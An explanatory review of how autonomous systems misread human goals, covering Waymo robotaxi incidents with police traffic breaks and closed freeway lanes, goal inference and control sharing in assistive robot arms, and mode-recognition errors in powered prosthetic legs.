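In early November 2026, a Waymo on a California freeway tried to overtake a Highway Patrol car that was running a traffic break. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap where crews can remove debris or deal with an accident. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

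An officer running a traffic break signals through his driving and makes no gesture. A slow, erratic vehicle could move the same way, and a careful driver might want to pass it. Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind because the swerving car was a police car with its lights on. If a driverless car's candidate explanations don't include "the police are holding back all traffic", its software has to choose among the others, some of which favour overtaking. It is unknown whether this is what happened to the Waymo.

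Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026, after more than a dozen incidents in which they passed ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. The second possible cause resembles the school-bus fault.

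After Waymo resumed freeway trips in the summer, its cars again had incidents in closed lanes, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. It filed a recall over closed lanes, number 26E086, on the same day as the one over officers' signals, but did not yet have a permanent fix for the closed-lane problem. A company spokesperson told Engadget (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) that both recalls were standard steps in improving the technology as it moves into more complex conditions.

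In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* (July 2026), the US regulator NHTSA reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Some cars drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and flashing lights. In a letter to the whole industry, NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

### Waymo's crash record

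Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes, and Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* mentions a peer-reviewed study by Waymo that found a significantly lower crash rate. Since 2020, its driverless cars have been in more than 1,600 collisions that led to police reports, but that total includes crashes that other drivers caused. Three of the collisions were fatal, and the Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them.

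These comparisons come from Waymo, though peer review gives the published study more weight than a press statement. They cover all driving, and police-controlled intersections are a small part of that, so a car could handle them badly and still have an excellent average. Crash rates also leave out cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone or holds up an ambulance.

The evidence of poor performance is also incomplete. The recall over officers' signals describes one low-speed crash, and nobody can calculate a failure rate or compare it with human drivers' without knowing how many times Waymo's cars obeyed an officer correctly. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on how often they do so but still decided, in December 2025, to recall its cars.

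## How does a robot come to pursue a goal its operator does not have?

Nobody outside Waymo can check which explanations its software evaluated when one of its cars tried to overtake the police during a traffic break. With a robot arm, researchers can deliberately leave the operator's goal off the robot's list of possible goals and observe the effect. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) did this with 18 people and a Kinova arm in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*.

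A robot may help with the wrong thing because the operator's goal is not among those it considers. It may also treat its own movements as evidence of what she wants, misjudge how her signals relate to her goal, or hold on to a goal she has dropped. These errors can occur even when every sensor and motor works properly.

### The true goal is not on the list

In a task called "deceptive grasping", participants had to pick up an object that stood behind the gap between two others. The assisted arm had the positions of the two front objects but not of the target. It used linear blending, and its share of the control rose with its confidence, up to 80%.

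The arm swung between the two objects on its list while participants pushed towards the third. One participant thought the task was impossible and said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" People took longer with this help than with the joystick alone. The researchers also tested the same kind of help with a list of objects built from the arm's own camera images. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

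| Rating | Joystick only | Help, target missing from list | Help, list built from camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot recognized the objective | 2.44 | 2.05 | 5.05 |
| Felt in control | 5.78 | 4.06 | 4.67 |
| Speed | 4.61 | 2.06 | 5.17 |
| Robot was helpful | 2.06 | 1.83 | 5.16 |
| Robot was trustworthy | 4.33 | 2.06 | 5.06 |
| Frustration | 1.61 | 5.28 | 2.11 |

No participant preferred the help with the incomplete list. Most preferred the camera version, and 38% preferred the joystick alone.

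The arm's confidence formula explains the swinging:

confidence in an object = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

Agreement is 1 when the operator pushes straight at the object, 0 when she pushes at right angles to it or lets go of the stick, and −1 when she pushes directly away. Distance is measured from the hand to the object. The paper gives no unit, but metres are the most plausible, because in centimetres the second term would be almost zero until the hand was nearly touching something.

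Suppose the two known objects are 12 centimetres apart and the hand is one centimetre left of the midpoint between them. The operator pushes straight ahead, towards the target. The left object scores 0.666 and the right one 0.653, so the arm pulls left. She corrects this by turning her push 2 degrees to the right. Now the left object scores 0.655 and the right one 0.663, so the arm pulls right, and she has to correct it again. The formula counts each correction as evidence that she wants the other object.

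She also has little control over the arm. If the robot's share of control is at its limit and both commands are at the arm's top speed of 5 centimetres a second, her command moves the hand forward at 1 centimetre a second while the robot's command moves it sideways at 4.

If the target had been on the list and 10 centimetres ahead, it would have scored 0.93 and the arm would have helped her reach it. The camera version used the same formula and blending, so the incomplete list probably caused the difference in ratings.

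Belsare and colleagues designed the task to be easy by hand and hard for the assisted arm, so it shows how bad the results of a missing goal can be, but not how often this would happen in a home. In another of their tasks, the list of goals was correct at first and became outdated as objects moved on the table, but the assistance still saved people time and effort compared with the joystick.

### Why the belief gives no warning

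Replacing the confidence formula with Bayes's rule would not have revealed the missing object. Suppose someone who wanted the left object would make this operator's movements once in 1,000 attempts, and someone who wanted the right one would make them once in 100,000. Both explanations are poor, but the left one is 100 times better than the right. If the two objects started out equally probable, the robot would now assign the left one a probability of 0.99.

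The sum that Bayes's rule divides by was tiny, which was a warning that neither object explained the movement. Dividing by that sum makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, so they no longer show how small it was.

To detect that the true goal is missing from its list, a robot needs to compare how well its model fits the signals with the fit it would expect if the goal were on the list. A small sum isn't enough evidence, because any long series of signals is improbable. Thirty pushes that each had a probability of 0.8 have a joint probability of about 0.001, even though the model predicted each one well.

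Designers usually fix the rationality coefficient β in advance, but a robot can also estimate it along with the goal. The estimate rises when the operator's movements look efficient for some goal on the robot's list, and falls when they look almost random for every goal on it. A low estimate may mean that the operator is careless, or that she is skilfully pursuing a goal that is not on the list.

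In the two-cup example, suppose the operator wants the bowl behind the cups and pushes straight ahead five times. The robot starts with equal belief in β = 1 and β = 5. A forward push has a likelihood of 0.351 at β = 1 and 0.181 at β = 5, whichever cup the robot assumes she wants. After five pushes, the robot's belief in each cup is still 0.5, but its belief that β is 1 has risen to 0.96.

Her next push happens to go left. A robot with β fixed at 5 would now assign a 99% probability to her wanting the left cup. The robot that estimates β assigns only 74%, so with a threshold of 80% it leaves her in control.

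But the warning can come late. In this example, a forward push is 0.3 worse than the best push for either cup. When the hand is farther back, a forward push is almost as good as the best one. Suppose the cups are 10 centimetres apart and the hand starts 60 centimetres back. After the hand has moved 40 centimetres straight ahead, its total path to either cup is only about 0.4 centimetres longer than the shortest path, so anyone watching would think she wanted a cup. When the hand reaches the gap between the cups, the extra distance is almost 5 centimetres.

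### Predicting people with an estimated β

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues used an estimated β to predict where a person would walk, so that a small drone could cross a room without hitting her. She wasn't directing the drone, but the drone had the same problem of interpreting her movements with an incomplete list of goals.

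One experiment replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people to a simulated drone. One version of the drone had β fixed at 10, so it relied on its predictions. Another had β fixed at 0.05, so it hardly relied on them. A third continually estimated β from a set of about ten values.

When people walked straight to a goal that the drone's model included, all three versions did about equally well. In a second set of walks, people went around a coffee spill that was missing from the model. The version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance from the person. Both fixed versions came closer and took longer to reach their destination.

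In the third set, people visited two known goals and then walked to an unknown one. All three versions kept a similar distance, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster. It could rely on its predictions for the first two stretches and move more cautiously for the last.

These results took little computation. The people had walked without the simulated drone in the room, though, so the test doesn't show how they would have reacted to it. The drone's estimate of β gradually returns to an even spread, which gives recent movements more weight. Otherwise the drone would keep treating a person as unpredictable long after they had walked around a spill.

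A drone that planned with a β of zero might find no safe route, because it would have to allow for the person going anywhere. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) therefore sets a minimum β above zero, based on how wide a range of human actions the robot should guard against.

### Giving control back

A drone with uncertain predictions can keep farther away. An assistive arm has to decide whether to help at all. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, let the estimated β make that decision. Their system calculates a separate value for each goal on the list:

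estimated β = (number of updates × number of control dimensions) ÷ (2 × excess cost)

The system finds the excess cost by adding the cost of the operator's path so far to the cost of the best path from there to the goal, then subtracting the cost of the best path from the start to the goal. The formula includes the number of updates because even a good operator makes more small errors the longer she steers.

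The system picks the most probable goal and gives the operator a 1 ÷ β share of the control, using the β for that goal, or full control if β is below 1. For example, after 10 updates with three control dimensions, an excess cost of 3 gives a β of 5, so the operator keeps 20% of the control. An excess cost of 20 gives a β of 0.75, so the operator has full control.

Like any β, the result depends on the units the designer uses for cost. The formula can also produce an enormous β at the start of a movement, when the excess cost can be close to zero. Zurek and colleagues prevent this by adding a constant to the excess cost, so that confidence has to build up over time.

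A simulation showed the difference between belief and confidence by following an ideal path to a goal that was not on a robot arm's list. The robot's belief in one of the known goals quickly rose to 1. An arm that set its share of control by belief would have taken over completely and gone to the wrong place. The estimated β, which measures confidence, stayed low for every known goal, so the new system would have left the operator in full control.

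An older method gives the robot more control as the hand nears a known goal. It also failed, because the operator's route to the unknown goal passed close to a known one and the arm pulled her towards it. The same thing happened when she wanted to pour from a cup and the robot's list of goals contained only places to reach for.

When β is low for every goal, the system asks the operator to demonstrate what she wants. It learns a cost function from a few demonstrations and adds the new goal to its list. In a user study with a simulated arm, the system did well on tasks already on its list and significantly outperformed earlier methods on new ones.

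The drawback is that the operator gets no help with a new task until she has done it several times herself. That may be acceptable for someone who controls a joystick well, but a person who needs an assistive arm may want help with pouring because she finds it very difficult to do by joystick.

### Building a better list

A robot that can find the missing goal itself spares the operator this work. In the deceptive-grasping study, the software for the camera version of the arm removes the table and background from the depth image and uses an object detector to count the objects. It then groups the remaining points into that number of clusters and treats the centre of each cluster as a candidate goal.

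When participants had to move two objects onto pedestals, the camera version of the arm took about eight seconds (10.5%) longer than an arm with a complete and correct list, and required 16.3% more effort. It was still significantly faster than the joystick alone.

The method depends on an accurate count of the objects. If the detector misses one of two neighbouring objects, the software may merge them into one cluster and send the hand to the empty space between them. The depth camera also works poorly at close range, so the list stops updating as the hand approaches an object. The researchers also gave the software the locations where objects could go, so it only had to determine what to pick up.

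A list of objects also leaves out everything the operator might want to do besides grasping them. Fu and colleagues use a language model to propose goals such as opening the oven, and track these goals with a particle filter, which represents uncertainty as a set of weighted guesses called particles. Each particle is a possible goal, and its weight is the robot's estimate of how likely that goal is. New evidence changes the weights, and the software regularly replaces the guesses themselves.

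The software has to decide when it has enough guesses. It asks the language model for many proposals at once, groups those that mean the same thing, and goes through them until the estimated coverage reaches 0.95:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once ÷ total number of proposals)

Suppose after 40 proposals, two goals have come up only once and all the others more than once. Coverage is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, so the software stops and discards the two rare goals. In a cluttered kitchen, where the proposals vary more, it keeps going and the list grows longer.

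Coverage estimates how likely the next proposal is to be one the software has already seen, so it doesn't measure whether the operator wants something the model would never propose. Discarding rare proposals also makes the list most likely to miss unusual wishes, such as using a mug to hold a door open.

If the operator's pushes point away from every candidate goal, the robot stops helping and, in its next request to the language model, includes the goals it has ruled out. In the deceptive-grasping layout, this would happen only after the hand had passed between the two front objects.

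Twelve people compared this system with the joystick alone and with two other assisted systems, and eleven liked it best. Participants spent less time steering with it than with the joystick alone, but they were no more successful and took about as long overall.

CASPER, one of the other systems, also uses an AI model to predict the operator's goal, but it picks a single goal and automates the whole action. It often guessed wrong, and participants had to override it until it guessed correctly. One complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

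In one scene, the robot had no prepared skills, so participants had to steer it through the whole first attempt. The robot then wrote a program for each task based on what they had done, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded within the 90-second limit. Participants got three attempts only with this system, so their own practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also put printed markers on the objects, which prevented recognition errors that would occur in a real kitchen.

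### The robot's own motion as evidence

Even with a complete list, a robot can become more confident in a guess by acting on it, while the operator does nothing. In the confidence formula from the deceptive-grasping study, an operator who does nothing has an agreement of 0 with every object, so the score depends only on distance. When the hand is 0.3 metres from an object, the score is 0.7 × e^(−0.3) = 0.52. As the robot moves towards the object, the score rises, reaching 0.63 at 0.1 metres.

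Suppose two objects are 30 centimetres apart, and the operator lets go of the stick when the robot's hand is 30 centimetres from one and 31 centimetres from the other. Their scores differ by only 0.005. After the robot moves 20 centimetres towards the nearer object, the scores differ by about 0.10. The initial one-centimetre difference may have been an accident, but it now looks like a clear preference for the nearer object.

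Belsare and colleagues intended the robot to take control when the operator gives no input. This is convenient for an operator who is already steering toward the right object and wants to rest her hand. But an operator may also let go because she is undecided or doesn't understand what the robot is doing.

This formula at least has no memory, so if the operator pushes firmly towards the other object, that object immediately scores higher. The problem is worse in methods that accumulate evidence from distance over time, such as Jain and Argall's. By the time the operator corrects the robot, it may have collected several seconds of evidence that it produced itself.

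One remedy is to use only the operator's commands as evidence of her goal, as Javdani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues do. This removes the direct loop, but an indirect one remains, because her commands are partly reactions to the robot. If the arm drifts left and she pushes right to stop it, her push looks like evidence of a goal on the right, even if her goal is straight ahead. The same loop made the arm swing. To avoid it, a model would have to predict how people correct a robot as well as how they steer towards a goal.

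Tests without assistance can't reveal either loop. In the GUIDER experiments by Kenny and colleagues, the robot gave no help, so the operator produced all the hand motion that the software used as evidence. On average, the hand started 34 centimetres from the target and was 25 centimetres away by the time the prediction was right. If the robot had been helping, it would have produced some of that movement itself, and a wrong early guess could have moved the hand towards the wrong object.

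### The model of the operator is wrong

A robot with too high a β may act on a single mistaken push, but if the operator's errors are random, her later pushes will usually correct the robot.

Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose the operator wants the right cup, but a stiff wrist turns each of her pushes slightly to the left. If each push has a likelihood of 0.6 for the left cup and 0.4 for the right, six pushes raise the robot's belief in the left cup from 0.5 to 0.92. Lowering β, which makes each push count as weaker evidence, only delays the mistake. With likelihoods of 0.55 and 0.45, the robot reaches the same belief after twelve pushes. The remedy is to model this operator's own errors, as *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* does for sip-and-puff users.

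In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) found that people's guidance differed systematically from their robot's model of it. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, keeping the cup close to the table. The model added up the cup's height at every point on the path, so the best path went straight down and then along just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural.

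The robot could not clearly identify what the person cared about from a single demonstration, but it could from all 12 together. More data helped because lowering the cup gradually, though an inefficient way to keep it low, doesn't point clearly to any other goal on the robot's list. The movements of the operator with the stiff wrist do point to another goal, so more data from her makes the robot more confident in the wrong one.

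The same researchers used an estimated β to decide how much a robot should learn when someone pushes its arm to correct it. The robot calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in the features its model includes, such as the height of the cup. If the person's push was close to this, she probably meant to change the height. If she pushed mostly sideways and the cup dropped a little as a side effect, β is low and the robot barely changes its settings.

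They tested this with another 12 people, who corrected either the height of a cup or its tilt. In half the tasks, the robot's model left out the feature the person was correcting. In those tasks, a robot with a fixed β changed other settings that had been right, and participants had to undo the changes. The robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement. When the model included the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly.

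Participants agreed that the robot with an estimated β made fewer unwanted changes. They didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because it still had no representation of the missing feature.

A robot can also fail to detect that it has misunderstood. In one test, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot's model did not include. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which the model did include, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. Other participants kept the cup away from themselves but passed it over the laptop, and the robot correctly inferred that nothing in its model explained these demonstrations. If a robot sees only demonstrations of the first kind, it may never detect its mistake.

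Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β doesn't show whether the operator's goal is missing from the robot's list or the robot's model of the operator is wrong. The robot should stop helping if the goal is missing, but if the operator has a tremor and wants something on the list, stopping takes help away from someone who needs it more than most. A system that gives control back whenever commands fit its listed goals poorly will tend to give less help to people whose hands are less precise.

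Designers could reduce this problem by first measuring each person's usual β on known goals, as Jain did, and having the robot react only when β drops well below that level. But a person's precision varies with tiredness and time of day, so some drops would still be false alarms.

The researchers also suggest that a robot carrying out a task could ignore corrections it can't explain. That prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the person who pushed the arm had a reason. If she was moving a hot cup away from a child the robot had not detected, ignoring her would leave the child at risk of a burn. In such a case, it is safer for the robot to stop and ask, as the researchers suggest for collaborative tasks.

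### The operator changes her mind

A robot that has correctly identified the operator's goal may still end up pursuing the wrong one if she changes her mind. The recursive method allows for such changes, but it also causes the robot's belief about her goal to weaken while she rests.

Fu and colleagues instead limit the damage by capping the belief in any goal at 0.95. In the cup example with β = 1, three pushes to the right would always bring the belief in the left cup just below 0.5, however many pushes to the left came before. Resting does not affect the cap. However, three slips in a row would also reverse the robot's guess, and the robot could never meet a stricter standard, such as 99% confidence before an irreversible action. Forgetting too easily can also be dangerous, for example if a car forgets a police officer's order to stop once the officer disappears behind a truck.

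These methods treat a change of goal as a gradual shift in the evidence. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) try to detect the moment the goal changes. Their robot takes turns cooking with a person who doesn't say what she is making. It has a list of 30 recipes, with many of the possible orders of steps for each.

After each of the person's steps, the robot checks whether her actions still fit a recipe. If they don't, it concludes that she has switched recipes. It then decides which of her earlier actions still matter, since some, such as chopping vegetables, are useful for both a salad and a stew. The robot drops the most specialized actions first, because these are the least likely to belong to the new recipe, and continues until the remaining actions fit a recipe. It keeps up to three such versions of her past actions and plans for all of them.

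The robot also tries to make the person's next steps more informative. It does the steps that many recipes share, which leaves the person with steps that only a few recipes need. Unlike a robot arm that moves sideways to test a guess, this robot does useful work while it gathers information.

The researchers simulated a change between every possible pair of recipes, 870 in all. The new method found the new recipe sooner, stopped making wrong guesses earlier and wasted fewer steps than a recursive method based on Jain and Argall's. It also did better when the simulated cook made a mistake in 10% of her steps. When the cook never changed her mind, the two methods stopped making wrong guesses at about the same point, roughly halfway through.

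The new method changes both how the robot detects changes and how it chooses its steps, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The only test with a real robot involved one of the researchers, who started making a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. With the new method, the robot detected the switch when she put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. With the recursive method, it didn't recognize the switch until the last step.

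The method takes 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action on a powerful graphics processor. This is acceptable between steps of a recipe but far too slow for a joystick that sends commands many times a second. The method also assumes that the robot can observe every step, nobody repeats a step, and the robot and the person strictly take turns.

The robot detects a change of goal when no recipe fits the person's actions. Zurek and colleagues use much the same evidence to detect a missing goal. If the cook switches to a dish that isn't among the 30, the robot will discard her earlier actions until the rest fit a recipe on its list, and then help her follow that recipe.

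## Can the operator notice a wrong guess and correct it?

The cook with the unlisted dish can still save her meal if she notices what the robot is preparing and stops it. Suppose a robot arm is moving towards the left cup and the operator wants the right one. To correct it, she has to notice the mistake early enough to respond, and her command must have enough weight to change the arm's motion. The robot must also treat that command as evidence against the left cup, or the arm will head for that cup again when she stops correcting it.

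Each condition can fail while the others hold. When two cups stand close together, the arm moves in almost the same direction for either, so the operator gets no early sign of a mistake. In the deceptive-grasping task, people could see the arm going the wrong way and pushed against it, but the arm's formula treated their pushes as evidence for another wrong object.

### Displaying the guess

A screen or a voice can tell the operator which goal the robot has inferred. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this on a robot arm with the same camera-based assistance as in the deceptive-grasping study. The inference and the blending stayed the same, and only what the operator saw or heard changed.

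Twenty-five people from a university campus used joysticks for two tasks. In one, they put bottles and condiments on a two-level shelf. In the other, they picked three items from a clutter of six and put each in the right recycling bin. The table describes the six conditions and shows which one participants preferred for each task.

| Condition | What the operator saw or heard | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
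|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | Nothing | 4% | 8% |
| Help without a display | Nothing | 8% | 4% |
| Help, simple picture | A box around the top guess | 24% | 48% |
| Help, full picture | Boxes, names and confidence scores for all candidates | 52% | 16% |
| Help, brief speech | The name of the top guess, whenever it changed | 12% | 16% |
| Help, full speech | The name and score of every candidate above 40% | 0% | 8% |

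With each of the four displays, the inferred goal matched the true one more of the time and switched less often than with no display. This held in both tasks, and the displays did not differ significantly from one another. The inference software was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from how people steered. Operators can steer to correct a wrong guess as soon as they see the box on the wrong bottle, and they have less reason to make movements that might mislead the robot's inference when the box is on the right one.

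Belsare and colleagues measure corrections by the number of switches. A low number alone would be ambiguous, because an operator who has given up on correcting a wrong guess also causes few switches. But the guesses were also right more of the time, so people had not simply given up.

Showing the full belief did not reliably help more than showing the top guess. The single box significantly raised trust in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a scale of 1 to 7, and no other display did so in either task. Most participants liked the confidence scores when filling shelves, but far fewer did in the cluttered sorting task, where one said they didn't even look at the numbers. Full speech was the least popular display, and one person found it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". An operator can glance at a box when she chooses, but a spoken list distracts her while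 she steers and may be out of date before it ends. Some people still preferred brief speech because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

Participants knew which condition they were using, which could have influenced their ratings. The researchers leave testing with people who have motor impairments to future work. A display is also less useful when the object the operator wants is not on the robot's list. It would show the operator that the robot had guessed wrong, but the operator could not use the joystick to select the right object.

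### Revealing the guess through motion

The arm's own movement can also show the operator what the robot has inferred, without a screen to look at. A movement is legible if an observer can easily tell which goal it is heading for. The shortest path is often not very legible, because it may be almost the same for two neighbouring objects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, have the robot choose the motion with the highest value of

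λ × legibility − distance left to the inferred goal

where

legibility = log P(motion | inferred goal) − log P(motion | most probable rival goal)

The probabilities come from the noisy-rational model of how a person would steer towards each goal, which the robot applies to its own motion. The designer sets λ, which determines how much progress the robot gives up for clarity. If λ is zero, the robot takes the direct path.

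Suppose two cups stand 10 centimetres apart and the hand is 60 centimetres back, midway between them. The robot has inferred that the left cup is the target. The table shows the effect of moving the hand one centimetre in each of three directions. Legibility is proportional to the value in the last column.

| Direction | Closer to left cup | Closer to right cup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the left cup | 1.00 cm | 0.99 cm | 0.01 cm |
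| 30 degrees further left | 0.87 cm | 0.77 cm | 0.09 cm |
| Directly sideways | 0.08 cm | −0.08 cm | 0.17 cm |

Turning 30 degrees makes the motion about seven times as legible but reduces progress by 13%. Moving directly sideways is clearest but barely brings the hand closer to the cup.

Twenty people tried the method in a simulation with two neighbouring goals. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked participants whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred.

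| Result | Direct path (λ = 0) | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Rating for intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Rating for collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With the direct path, people did little better than guessing between the two goals. Doubling λ from 5 to 10 barely improved their understanding, and some participants found the robot too assertive at 10.

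Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion reduced the average size of their joystick commands by 27% and raised their ratings for intuitiveness and collaboration. It also lengthened the average trial from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds because the arm took a less direct route. The extra time is probably worth it for someone who finds the joystick tiring, but less so for someone who steers easily and wants to finish quickly.

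These results mainly show that people can recognize a correct guess and then steer less. Liu and colleagues did not directly test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They suggest that legible motion could make such a mistake more noticeable but also harder to ignore, since the arm would be moving firmly towards the wrong object. They also tested only two goals at a time, with neither behind the other.

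### Limiting the robot's share of control

An operator who has noticed a mistake can still lose the contest with the robot. In Liu and colleagues' system, her share of the control is

operator's share = 0.6 − 0.4 × confidence factor × distance factor

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. The confidence factor is zero until the robot's belief in its top guess passes 0.6, then rises steadily to 1. The distance factor rises as the hand nears the inferred goal. The robot's share therefore ranges from 40% to 80% while the operator is steering. By this formula, the robot still has 40% in the low-confidence setting, which the paper describes as full user control.

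In a linear blend, opposite commands at top speed cancel when the operator and the robot each have half the control. Close to the wrong box, the robot has half the control when its belief in that box is only 0.7. Above that, she cannot pull the hand away by force alone. Her pushes also lower the robot's belief in the wrong box, which returns control to her, but this takes longer if the belief started high.

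If a designer caps the robot's share below one half, the operator can always override a wrong guess, but the robot also helps less when its guess is right. Suppose the robot is heading for the correct cup, and a tremor turns the operator's push 30 degrees off course. The last column of the table shows how fast the hand then drifts sideways.

| Robot's share | Robot wrong, operator pushes directly against it | Robot right, operator's push 30 degrees off |
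|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hand moves her way at 100% of top speed | Drifts at 50% of top speed |
| 0.1 | Her way at 80% | Drifts at 45% |
| 0.4 | Her way at 20% | Drifts at 30% |
| 0.5 | Stands still | Drifts at 25% |
| 0.8 | Robot's way at 60% | Drifts at 10% |

With any cap below 0.5, more than half of the operator's error remains in the motion. This most disadvantages people with imprecise hands, who benefit most from the robot's help. Such a cap may still be worthwhile if the arm is carrying something hot, or if the robot's guesses are often wrong.

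The robot could instead take a large share of control by default and reduce it when the operator pushes against its motion. That would avoid much of the trade-off for someone with steady hands, but it could withdraw help from someone with a tremor, as could giving control back when β is low.

Liu and colleagues' robot also takes full control when the operator lets go of the joystick, so an operator who lets go because the arm has alarmed her gets the opposite of what she wants. A separate stop button would avoid this because the robot would not have to infer why she let go.

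### Powered legs that misread the next step

A joystick operator usually has several seconds to correct a robotic arm. Someone walking on a powered prosthetic leg may have less than half a second, and her weight may be on the leg when the error occurs.

These legs typically have a separate control mode for each kind of ground, such as level floors, ramps and stairs. The mode determines how the knee bends and resists during each phase of a step. Software chooses the mode using sensors in the leg, and some research systems also use the electrical activity of the remaining thigh muscles. Commercial legs do not yet use muscle signals, according to *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration* (Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan, 2025).

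*Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* distinguishes two kinds of error. In a steady-state error, the software misreads a step while the wearer continues the same activity, such as walking on a level floor. In a transitional error, it misreads a change from one activity to another. Transitional errors are more common and can be especially dangerous, for example at the top of a staircase, but steady-state errors are harder for the wearer to anticipate.

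NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014) describes an experiment in which Zhang, Liu and Huang programmed a powered knee to make errors on purpose. Five able-bodied people, using an adaptor, and two people with above-knee amputations walked on it. They did not notice some errors, particularly brief ones and those that occurred when their weight was off the leg. Longer errors disturbed them more, as did errors that occurred while the leg was bearing weight or that greatly changed the mechanical work the knee performed. The researchers proposed counting these "critical errors" separately when judging recognition software. A program with fewer errors overall could still be more dangerous if more of them were critical.

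In a second experiment, Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) switched the knee to the right mode at the wrong time (*Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*). The participants were again five able-bodied people and two amputees, and each had practiced for at least ten hours. They walked between level ground and a ramp while the researchers switched the mode at one of ten moments, spread over the step before the change of ground and the step after it.

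Switching was safe within a window of about three or four phases of the step. For the able-bodied participants, this window lasted from shortly before the prosthetic foot left the old surface until it landed on the new one. Earlier and later switches disturbed people's balance. In one trial, as an amputee walked down the ramp onto level ground, the knee switched too late and bent too far under him. About 400 milliseconds after the switch, the rotation of his body went outside its normal range.

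The effect of an error depended heavily on its timing. When the knee switched late as able-bodied wearers walked up a ramp, a change in work of only 0.007 joules per kilogram of body weight was outside the tolerable range while they stood on the prosthetic leg alone. A change of about 0.060 joules per kilogram was tolerable when both feet were on the ground and the prosthetic foot was about to lift off.

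Everyone recovered from these mistimed switches and completed every transition without stopping, but they did so by regaining their balance, and nothing they did changed the leg's mode selection. They wore a safety harness, and the experiment did not include stairs, where Zhang and colleagues expect a mistimed switch could make someone trip.

Wearers may also have trouble telling what the leg has done. The 2021 paper *Mechanisms of neuro-robotic prosthesis operation in leg amputees* reports that commercial legs provided no sensory feedback about their movement or contact with the ground, so wearers had to rely on sight. According to *Intuitive and versatile bionic legs*, errors are hard for wearers to understand and compensate for because the link between muscle signals and the leg's behaviour is a "complex black box" to them.

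People's reports of the same fault also vary. In *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception*, Naseri, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave a powered knee faulty settings for 200 milliseconds at a time while seven amputees walked on level ground. They had chosen the settings for each person beforehand so that a third of the faults should have felt negligible or small, a third medium and a third large. In the main experiment, participants rated about half as negligible or small and only 18% as large. Naseri and colleagues think this was partly because people reacted quickly enough to soften some faults and kept changing how they recovered. A powered leg that relied on the wearer's impressions to identify its wrong guesses would therefore get inconsistent information.

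It may be safest to stop badly timed guesses from taking effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest blocking a mode switch during any phase when it would disturb the wearer's balance. Like a cap on a robot arm's control, this also affects correct guesses, because the leg must wait for the next safe phase. Many commercial devices avoid the problem by having the wearer switch modes manually, for example with a remote control. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* suggests that manufacturers prefer this because a wrong guess can cause a catastrophic loss of balance. Manual switching is more cumbersome, and a wearer can still forget to do it.

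Designers can also limit the harm from a wrong guess. *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* reports average delays of 300 to 1,000 milliseconds in recognizing a change of terrain, which would have been far too long in the trial where the amputee lost his balance. But the exoskeleton assists the wearer's own leg and has joints that move freely sideways, so a wrong mode is less likely to cause a fall.

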